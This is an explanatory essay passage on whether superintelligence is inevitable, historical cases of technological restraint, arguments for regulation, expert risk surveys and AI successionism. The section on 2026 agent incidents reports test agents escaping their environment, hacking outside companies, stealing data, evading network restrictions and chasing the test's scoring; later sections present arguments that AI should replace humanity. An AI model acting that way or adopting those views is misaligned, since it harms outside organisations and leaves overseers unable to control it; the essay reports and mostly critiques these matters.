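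Simultaneous invention lends the first thesis some support. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on the same day in 1876, so the world would probably have had telephones without either of them. But we can infer little from this about who would own the network or what a call would cost. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of household refrigerators, which could have run on gas. Most run on electric motors because the electricity industry influenced consumers' choices decades ago. In *Technocalvinism*, his reply to Mechanize, Drago argues that people can at least influence which technologies come first. This approach, called differential development, could mean building tools that strengthen workers before building their replacements. The order matters a great deal if people need time to adapt.

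Many people inside the large AI companies seem to share the determinists' forecast but not their enthusiasm. The employee who told Teslo that nobody could now stop superintelligence spoke "the way one states a banal fact about tides". She was struck that he was helping to build it, yet sounded to her as if someone else, somewhere else, had already decided what humans would be for. She also insists that such beliefs are sincere, not "marketing hype".

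O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, is far more suspicious. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), he treats inevitability as a political story that benefits the people who tell it. When technology leaders say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". He argues that forecasters have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the twentieth century, which is always soon enough to justify huge investments but far enough away to put off accountability. Investors then fund the predicted technology, researchers follow the money, and governments hold back from regulating their national champions. Other kinds of AI go short of funds, and the future comes to resemble the forecast because the forecast attracted the resources.

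O'Sullivan and Teslo could both be right, since people often sincerely believe what suits their employer. But a convenient belief can still be true, and O'Sullivan's account of motives can't settle whether this one is. His argument about money is better. If the forecast comes true partly because people fund it, they could withdraw the funding. But no single investor or engineer can withdraw enough of it, for the same reason that one cautious company could not stop Critch's production web. O'Sullivan's own proposals, which include proof of safety before deployment and international limits on the most dangerous research, rely on collective action. He is less convincing when he treats superintelligence as remote speculation that distracts from surveillance and bad working conditions. Those harms are real, but by late 2026 mathematicians were scrutinising a claimed AI-assisted proof of the Riemann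 Hypothesis, and more capable systems no longer looked so remote.

That claimed proof prompted Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, to publish an essay on X on 22 November 2026. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, quotes him criticising "a particular form of lazy thinking" in the industry, in which people assume superintelligence is inevitable and ask only how to build it safely. Wang wants people to have "greater agency and empowerment" instead of handing over control, and he does not expect safety work alone to achieve this. According to TheWrap, he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He thinks the whole industry would have to leave its "default path".

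Wang begins by announcing that superintelligence is "arriving", but he treats the later steps as undecided, above all how far AI may improve itself and how much of society people let it run. In a separate post he offered some evidence that companies can choose. Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had asked all laboratories to devote most of their computing to customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. Meta makes its money from consumer services, so this request may be easier for Meta to make than for its rivals to accept. One firm's delay also shows only that its managers can slow a launch, not that the industry can change course.

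### What people have declined to build

The history of technology is a better test of determinism than people's motives are. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observes that people leave most possible technologies unbuilt, including some valuable ones. For about three decades from the 1970s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that killed about 500,000 people a year. Progress can be slow even without a ban. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought" and that people make real choices about technology.

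Her list includes recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments because they feared creating dangerous microbes. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and ruled out some experiments entirely. The American government issued formal guidelines the next year and relaxed them as experience accumulated without the feared accidents. By 1982 American patients could get insulin made by engineered bacteria. In today's terms, this was a short pause followed by pacing, and it worked because the scientists who wanted to do the experiments were also the ones worried about them.

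Restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, many governments then banned the cloning of people, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so biological difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the lack of human clones.

Heritable genome editing changes DNA that children pass on to their own descendants. Grace finds it notable that countries hold back from altering human genes even though it might make them more competitive and no explicit agreement forbids it. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. His experiment did not start a race, so a norm like this can survive a violation.

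Nuclear power is a less clear-cut case. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power and China keeps building more reactors. Caution is only part of the explanation, because high costs also discouraged construction. Still, different countries have made very different choices about the same technology. If civilisation's course were fixed, politics should not make that much difference.

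| Technology | Who could do it | How visible it was | What people gave up | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small research community | Fairly visible, through grants and publications | Some experiments, mostly for a short time | A brief pause, then rules that loosened |
| Human cloning | Specialised laboratories | A birth would be hard to hide for ever | Little, since most people can have children in other ways | Restraint has held |
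| Heritable genome editing | A growing number of laboratories | Partly visible, but He worked largely in secret | Modest benefits, since embryo screening can prevent many inherited diseases | One prominent breach, then continued restraint |
| Nuclear power | States and large utilities | Very visible | A major source of energy, but one with substitutes | Countries went different ways |

Restraint seems to have lasted where few people could do what was forbidden, others would notice if they did, and holding back meant giving up fairly little. Frontier AI meets the first condition for now, because only a handful of companies can afford to train the largest models. It partly meets the second. A giant data centre is hard to hide, but a better training method can fit in a short document, and outsiders can't easily see how a company uses AI internally. Whether inspectors could detect these is a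 question of technical enforcement.

AI fails the third condition badly. Wang expects it to outperform the best humans in nearly every field, and a technology that could do that has no obvious substitute. It also has military uses, which have strained even formal arms-control treaties. Millions of people already rely on AI, whereas the scientists at Asilomar acted before there was an industry to protect. A determinist can therefore accept every case in the table and still argue that people have only ever refused technologies they could manage without. That is the best argument for treating AI as unstoppable, but it depends on the strength of incentives rather than on a supposed law of history, and governments can change incentives.

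Grace also argues that the expected gain depends on what people believe. If a particular kind of AI would probably ruin the people who built it, they would have no good reason to build it, though they might still do so by mistake. Restraint would then depend on convincing a small number of developers and governments that the danger was real, which is hard but doesn't require defying an economic law. She also criticises the habit of treating any pressure as if it were infinite, and so dismissing a delay because it can't last for ever. Her list can't show how often restraint works, since she chose cases of restraint and partly guessed at their economic value, but it is enough to refute the claim that restraint never works.

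### Will people keep control anyway?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that superintelligence is about to take over. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can change, though they consider it important enough to compare with electricity and the internet. After a method is invented, someone has to turn it into a product, others have to learn to use it, and institutions have to reorganise around it. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned their buildings and working methods around many small motors.

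Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can kill people. American hospitals had used a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, before researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They think that as AI takes over tasks, more human jobs will consist of directing and checking it. Companies will have good commercial reasons to keep it controllable, because customers abandon products that misbehave.

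Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience rather than leave everything to the market. Resilience is the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it whatever its source, and building it includes reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. They accept these milder interventions but reject drastic ones, such as keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands, since a single failure or abuse could then do enormous damage.

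The survey is old by the standards of this field, and Wang's essay gives a more recent view from inside it. He says that AI now lacks "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" rather than intelligence. The same obstacles delayed the benefits of electricity in factories, so his list fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But Wang draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks two years of work on such problems came close to solving programming. He has an interest in saying so, and programming is also an unusually easy case. A programmer can test the output in minutes, needs no licence to use it, and can undo most mistakes before they affect anyone. None of this is as easy in a hospital, so rapid progress in software does not refute the forecast of slow adoption elsewhere.

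AI research is more like programming than medicine, because a laboratory can put a new model to work on its successor without waiting for hospitals, courts or schools to adopt anything. Wang thinks models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of this research. If he is right, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection against a sudden jump in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably reply that AI also needs real-world experience to improve, and can get it only as fast as the real world allows. Outsiders can't yet tell who is closer to the truth, because companies publish so little about how much of their research AI does.

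Slow adoption is not much comfort about gradual disempowerment either. Even in the fastest version of the earlier growth example, where AI-run firms grow by 30% a year and human-run firms by 5%, the AI-run firms take about 21.5 years to go from 1% of output to half, which is already slow by Silicon Valley's standards. A slower transition would give voters and regulators more time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to use that time, but nothing guarantees that they will.

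In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. The two groups still disagreed about what was likely, but the pair accepted that AI able to do almost everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Both groups said that AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems, and that governments should watch for secret, rapid self-improvement by AI inside a laboratory.

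## Why would governments need to step in?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI, yet even they want governments to monitor the laboratories. Others want governments to do far more, for four main reasons that don't depend on one another. A mistake with AI might be permanent. Developers would bear only a small part of the harm they risk causing. The people exposed to that risk never agreed to it. And AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have already done serious things that nobody authorised.

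### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Governments have mostly learned to regulate technology by responding to accidents. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the part that failed and regulators make every airline replace it. That method is useless if the first bad accident leaves nobody able to respond. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) warns that the answers will come too late. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

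People who want to act before there is proof often appeal to the precautionary principle. In its best-known version, the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. They could still delay for other reasons, or if the measures weren't worth their cost. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went further and wanted whoever proposes a risky activity, rather than the public, to bear the burden of proof.

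The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), that a strong principle of this kind forbids every option, including precaution itself. A regulator who demands extra years of trials for a new drug protects patients from hidden side effects, but others die waiting for a drug that works, so the principle forbids both quick and slow approval. Sunstein thinks it seems to give clear advice only because people notice one risk and overlook the other. Holding back AI is risky too, since people would go without whatever cures and wealth it might have brought.

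The usual reply is that only some losses are permanent. A country that holds AI back for five years and then finds it was safe can go ahead in the sixth, though it may be poorer for the delay, whereas a country that has lost the power to correct its AI systems can't reverse its decision. Sunstein accepts much of this, and in later work he defends a narrower principle for irreversible and catastrophic harm, under which society accepts limited losses to keep its options open, much as a householder buys fire insurance. Delay also causes some permanent losses, such as cancer deaths that an earlier cure would have prevented, but a society that has waited too long can still notice its mistake and change course.

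A delay is worth its drawbacks only if people learn something during it. If the important answers come too late, people could know no more after a five-year delay than they did before it. Supporters of a delay therefore need to say which tests or research would settle the matter.

The argument also covers fewer disasters than people often suppose. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction. People live in many places and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so whatever destroyed the world's institutions would need another way to kill the survivors. Loss of control, however, could be permanent even if nobody died, since an automated state that no longer needed its citizens might feed them well for centuries without any control over it on their part.

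### Who pays for a disaster?

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A factory that pours waste into a river makes too much of its product because people downstream bear part of the cost. An AI developer can likewise put at risk far more than it owns.

Suppose a firm gains 1 if its new system works and loses 2, everything it has, if the system causes a disaster. The rest of the world is affected too, so society as a whole gains 100 or loses 10,000. These numbers are invented. If *p* is the chance of disaster, the firm expects to come out ahead as long as

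(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 2

which is true whenever *p* is below one third. For society the condition is

(1 − *p*) × 100 > *p* × 10,000

which holds only while *p* is below 100 ÷ 10,100, or about 1%. Between 1% and 33%, then, a firm that looks after its own interests will go ahead when society should stop.

| Chance of disaster | What the firm can expect | What society can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +0.985 | +49.5 |
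| 1% | +0.97 | −1 |
| 10% | +0.70 | −910 |
| 30% | +0.10 | −2,930 |
| 40% | −0.20 | −3,940 |

Making the firm pay compensation would not close this gap, because the firm has only 2 to lose. A court that ordered it to pay 10,000 would bankrupt it and collect almost nothing.

The firm in this example also ignores most of the good it does, which is realistic. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations. If society's loss from the worst outcome were 50 instead of 10,000, society should accept a risk of up to two thirds, and the firm would be too cautious. Governments should then subsidise it rather than restrain it. The case for restraint therefore depends on the disaster being very large compared with the benefits, as it would be if people permanently lost control. It is much weaker for everyday failures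 such as a chatbot's bad advice.

Developers may not be careful enough even if a disaster would kill them too. Several people at Anthropic say publicly that AI could kill everyone, and they still work there. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the company in September 2026, said that developers who fear the technology also fear slowing down, because rivals could get ahead. If a rival would build the same system anyway, a firm that stops gives up the benefits of building it and makes the world hardly any safer.

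Competition also leaves the decision to the most optimistic firm. Suppose the true risk is 40%, too high even for a selfish firm, and each of five firms has a one-in-five chance of wrongly judging it to be below a third. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. A government could remove it by making one decision for everybody, though the government could also be wrong.

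### Did anyone agree to this?

Some people would object to the gamble even if the odds were good, because nobody asked them. In 2023, Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* already included the complaint that "a handful of CEOs" had decided for everyone else that superhuman AI should exist. Senator Bernie Sanders said in September 2026 that the public had had "virtually no input", as Common Dreams reported in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

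In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that it would be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton signed it, and so did people who agree on little else. Writing in Persuasion, Miotti names among the signatories Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; and Admiral Mike Mullen, once America's most senior military officer.

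Polls suggest this buy-in does not exist. On 13–15 September 2026, Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. In each country, 45% to 51% preferred a pause, saying AI was already advanced enough, while 31% to 40% wanted work on more powerful models to continue because of the benefits, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. In an Associated Press-NORC poll of American adults, published in October, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

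Support for a ban varies a good deal with the wording of the question. In early September, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely American voters about a bill to temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% were in favour and 25% against. The question combined the two measures, so people couldn't support only the pause. A week later, YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults for CBS News. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the country had to develop it, and faster than China. Many people could support both the bill and AI development, since a ban on superintelligence would leave most of today's AI alone, so the 68% doesn't measure support for stopping AI.

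Headlines about public fear also need careful reading. The 63% of Americans in the Politico poll who "fear AI could end humanity" include everyone who saw a "moderate" risk. When Ipsos asked a stricter question for ABC News and the Washington Post in October, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, while 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The public is therefore more worried about something close to what researchers call gradual disempowerment than about extinction.

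Requiring everyone's consent to every new risk is too demanding, because one person could then stop anything. Nobody asked pedestrians for their consent before the first cars appeared. Democracies settle such questions by letting elected representatives decide for everyone. The consent argument is therefore a good reason to take the decision away from a few companies, but it does not settle what a legislature should decide. A parliament that voted to go ahead after an open debate would have met most of its own citizens' objection, but it could not consent for foreigners or for people not yet born. Common Dreams reported that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, warned of "irreversible change" that would affect "generations of humanity to come".

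### What AI agents did in 2026

Until last summer, most evidence about AI escaping its operators' control came from laboratory experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the agents left their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted for days, and OpenAI learned of it only after Hugging Face raised the alarm. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. According to Information Age's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data*, the agents took data from Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs.

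Other developers then checked their own records. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. One of the models had released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. In September an OpenAI agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would pause other training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

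Many security specialists see this as a cybersecurity problem. Hussein Abbass, a professor at UNSW Canberra, called the Hugging Face attack a "seismic shift in cybersecurity". A Greek version of a Bloomberg article, published by Insider.gr, mentions gaps in OpenAI's test procedures, which suggests that better procedures might have prevented the attack. Hugging Face tried to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in its response, but their safety rules blocked it, so it contained the agents with help from a freely available Chinese model. No one died, and OpenAI could still switch its agents off. By the definition used here, this was not loss of control over society, because people corrected the systems once they knew what was happening.

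The incident is still evidence of more than weak passwords. OpenAI's own agents did serious harm without being told to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored, so AI agents don't need to hate humans or want power to cause this kind of harm. OpenAI could have shut the agents down, but for several days it didn't know that it needed to.

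Amodei wrote in September that a more capable swarm, no worse aligned than this one, "could have caused catastrophic damage", and that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He sells a competing product, and better defences could prove his forecast wrong. But it is now much easier to imagine one company's failed test leading to harm across many companies than to imagine that harm leading to permanent loss of control, for which the incidents provide hardly any evidence.

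### How likely do experts think a disaster is?

In the invented example, society should stop once the risk passes about 1%, so it matters whether the real risk is higher. There are no past cases to calculate it from, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it.

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest series of such surveys since 2016. It published the latest in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers counted. The main question was how likely future AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because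 a minority gave very high numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 survey ran from 0% to 70%.

| Who gave the estimate | What might happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 10% |
| AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | About 3% |
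| "Superforecasters" in the same tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | About 0.4% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills everyone within ten years | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | AI kills everyone within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% |

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics. Their figure is the only one that would lead the society in the example to go ahead rather than stop.

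Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that made modern AI possible, admits that his estimate has little basis. "Nobody knows how to estimate it," he told the BBC, as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hubinger gave his estimate within hours of Coxon's resignation and added that the risk from present models was low. Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that senior employees tended to be the most worried.

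Sceptics say such numbers only make a hunch look precise, and the latest survey gives them some support. Researchers' median estimate for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their median for the automation of every occupation was 2098. Nobody has fully explained the 56-year gap. Answers to the risk question have been more consistent. In 2023 respondents got one of three versions at random, and each version produced a median of 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and people may mistake a frequently repeated figure for independent confirmation. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, probably because they had absorbed the published surveys.

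The estimate also depends on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer of between 40% and 60% to a similar question, but people who attend an event about AI risk are hardly typical. The 90% of researchers who ignored AI Impacts' invitation may differ from those who replied, and people at the leading companies, who publish less and less, were probably underrepresented. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at those companies. The missing answers might therefore have raised or lowered the estimate.

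Commercial interest could distort the warnings too, since a company that calls its product dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. But companies have at least as much reason to play down risks that might bring in regulators, and Coxon says executives express fears in private that they soften for the press. His own resignation is also unlikely to have been meant to advertise his former employer. He may still be wrong, because people who doubt that AI will be powerful seldom join these companies, and employees spend their days with colleagues who think alike.

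Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, has a more substantial objection. As a mathematician, he accepts that AI now proves remarkable theorems, but he argues that the systems which have improved themselves so far did so towards goals that people had set, and that nobody has shown how such progress could sustain itself. He compares it to research on the origin of life, where chemists have made many components of a cell but can't get them to work together as a living one. He calls confident predictions of doom "irresponsible". His argument is a good reason to distrust Coxon's warning about the end of the decade, which depends on AI building its own successors. It is less reassuring about AI that people themselves keep improving and then put in charge of more and more, and a 3% risk would be compatible with nearly everything Klainerman says.

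Even researchers who take the danger seriously don't agree that development should slow down. Half of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. When asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

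## Should AI serve people or succeed them?

In a question to researchers, AI Impacts treated the permanent disempowerment of humanity as a disaster comparable to extinction. Successionists, who are content for AI to replace humanity, would not accept that description and may even hope for the outcome that governments are supposed to prevent.

People often confuse successionism with a milder view. Scott Alexander's *Against Against Handover* distinguishes "true successionism", which would let AI override human interests, from "handoverism", which puts human interests first but holds that well-aligned AI in positions of power might serve them best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible because he sees the state as a service provider. Cities would use robots to collect rubbish if they did it more safely than people, and he doesn't see why legislating should be different.

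Alexander's most modest proposal is to make robot soldiers loyal to democracy itself rather than to any official. A president who ordered a coup today would need human soldiers to carry it out, and many would refuse. Robot soldiers would otherwise obey whoever held the codes. He admits that his proposal is "more final" than relying on human soldiers. He also imagines voters electing an AI president. This is safer in one respect, because voters could remove a bad president at the next election but could not easily correct an army that had come to misunderstand what democracy requires. In both cases AI still works for people, however powerful it becomes, whereas successionists want it to inherit the world.

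### Minds made of something else

Hans Moravec's case for machine heirs starts from what makes a person matter. In *Mind Children* he imagines a robot surgeon that replaces a patient's brain a little at a time with a computer simulation of the same tissue. The patient is awake throughout and notices no difference. Moravec reasons that if she survives the operation, she was always a pattern of thought rather than tissue. A machine with a similar pattern would then matter as much as she does.

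Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk agreed that he was pro-human. Alexander repeats the story, from Business Insider, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the term, which is more often spelled "speciesism". He compared ignoring an animal's pain because of its species to ignoring a person's pain because of their race.

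If machines can suffer, this is a good argument for taking their suffering seriously, but not for letting them replace people, because we can treat them fairly without being replaced. Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill humanity and take Earth's resources. The aliens are cleverer than we are and probably just as conscious, yet he thinks even Page would fight them. Similarly, a Native American who wanted to stop English colonists from wiping out her people was not being racist. Rights to life, liberty and property also protect the less advanced side, so Alexander would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that did not want to replace people by force.

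### Better lives than ours

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), proposes that artificial beings replace humanity without force. He begins with the widely accepted principle that we should not benefit ourselves slightly by doing far greater harm to future generations, for instance by warming the climate. Our energy choices also affect who meets whom, and therefore which people will exist in two hundred years. Those people could not complain that we had made them worse off, since under a different policy they would never have been born. We still think it wrong to leave them a ruined planet. Shiller infers that what matters is how well future beings live, whoever they are. If so, we should also be willing to make a small sacrifice to give them much better lives.

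Shiller then assumes that engineers will be able to build beings with minds like ours in every way that matters, but without our cruelty, ageing or cancer. They would live better than people do and might need less land and energy. Once we can build them, he concludes, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and give them our resources. Nobody would have to die early. People would have fewer children or none, and the last generation would have its artificial offspring for company. He claims that this would be the decent thing for humanity to do, but not that it is a duty or that anyone should lose the right to have children.

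Shiller anticipates the suggestion that medicine could improve people instead. He replies that designing a good mind from scratch is easier than repairing one that evolved, and that even perfect humans would need farmland. He answers critics who value diversity by saying that designers could create far more varied minds than nature has. He would even accept keeping a small number of people for diversity's sake.

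That last concession weakens his argument more than he suggests. Suppose that a human life uses 10 units of resources and is worth 5, while an artificial life uses 1 unit and is worth 8. These invented numbers favour Shiller, since AI produces sixteen times as much value from each unit. A world with 1,000 units would produce a value of 8,000 if AI used them all and 7,925 if people kept 10 of them, which is less than 1% lower. If AI could live in space, leaving people the whole planet might reduce the total by an even smaller share, because Earth catches less than a billionth of the sun's light. Shiller's reasoning therefore supports creating a great many happy machines, but gives hardly any support to ending humanity.

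He may also underestimate how much a gentle extinction would harm the people who lived through it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we do, from medical research to raising children, would lose its point if we knew that humanity would end soon after our own deaths. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher suggests that human-like machines could carry on this "collective afterlife" and so give our lives more meaning. Perhaps they could for people who saw the machines as their heirs, but a woman who hoped that her grandchildren would speak Welsh might not take much comfort in machines that spoke it.

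### The next step in evolution

Other successionists care less about how much happiness the world contains than about where they think it is heading. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, wants people to embrace it. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, life, and now things that someone designs. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work. We can have intelligent children, for example, but we couldn't explain how to build one. Designed minds could understand and improve themselves, and Sutton thinks we should be proud of giving rise to them. He thinks we can choose whether to see them as offspring or as strangers. He says humanity's record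 is "far from perfect" and warns against feeling that things should always go our way because we were here first.

Patel replies that openness to change is no reason to accept every change. The Bolshevik revolution was also a change, and a Russian who was tired of the tsar still had good reason to ask what would replace him. Sutton partly agrees, since he wants any change to be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because consent means little if refusing would make no difference. He could answer that only the broad outcome is certain and that people may still influence how it happens.

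Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", is an online movement that began in 2022 and wants technology and markets to advance as fast as possible. Alexander quotes one of its websites: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." Its founders argued from physics that the universe favours structures that capture and use energy, that life is one such structure, and that machine civilisation would be a better one.

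Even if this were good physics, it would be a poor guide to what is good, since a tumour also captures energy very efficiently. The biologist T. H. Huxley, a prominent defender of Darwin, said in 1893 that moral progress depends on combating natural selection rather than imitating it. The next step could be a bad one, as in Nick Bostrom's scenario, where competition gradually eliminates play, art and even consciousness.

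Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm and organises events on the subject, takes this danger more seriously. He wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and so morally valuable that they would gladly let it decide the future of life. He compares humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asks why we should insist on the torch if something else could carry the flame further and produce kinds of experience that we can't imagine. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens with a response from Brad Carson, a former member of Congress: "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" Faggella's version of successionism is the hardest to dismiss of those described here, because it makes succession depend on the quality of the successor. But someone would have to judge that quality, and he and Carson would judge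 it very differently.

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suspects that such ideas will spread for another reason. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he argues that working on AI, or even thinking about it, is painful for people who believe it may end humanity, and that believing this end would be heroic or desirable relieves the pain. This may well explain why the idea attracts some people in Silicon Valley, but a comforting idea can also be true, so the arguments for it still need answers.

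### Heirs who differ from us

Robin Hanson's view is milder, in that he doesn't argue that AI should replace people. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he observes that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. He counts future AI systems as literal descendants. He argues that human evolution has worked mainly through culture rather than genes for hundreds of thousands of years, and that AI now absorbs nearly all of our culture that it can. On this view, AI values drifting away from ours would continue the drift that has always occurred between parents and children.

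One reader objected that Hanson had stretched the word "descendants". People care about their descendants because instinct and tradition lead them to care about their children, and redefining the word cannot make them feel the same way about software. An AI that left human children without land, income or influence would also fail one of Hanson's own tests, since he thinks the descendants most worth indulging include those "who least hurt other descendants".

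Patel draws a better lesson from the comparison with children. Sensible parents don't plan their son's career, but they do try to make him honest, so that he will behave decently if he ever holds power. For AI, this would mean letting its opinions drift while making sure it keeps its word and refuses to do harm. But parents have years to see how a child is turning out before he can do much damage, and people might have far less time with AI.

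### If the successor is conscious and kind

Many objections to AI succeeding people apply only to bad successors. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Alexandre Erler considers a proposal to prepare AI successors as insurance in case a pandemic or runaway climate change kills everyone. He doubts this would achieve much of value if the successors were not conscious. He argues that few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even one who played the piano superbly and finished our novel, if nobody would ever consciously read it. A world of brilliant machines that experience nothing seems similarly empty. Erler accepts that the reasons for creating successors would be much stronger if they were conscious, so this objection would disappear if engineers could build conscious AI.

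Most of Alexander's worries would disappear too. He hopes for successors that are conscious, live as distinct individuals and care about art, science and philosophy. At the other extreme, he imagines an AI that turns the galaxy into paperclips and feels nothing. Kindness would rule out the paperclips, but a kind machine might still have no interest in music. Alexander suspects that human music is a by-product of how our brains happen to work. If so, a mind with a different design could be good company without caring about music at all.

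Some people hope to avoid the problem by merging with AI, but Alexander doubts that this would help for long. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but now the human adds nothing.

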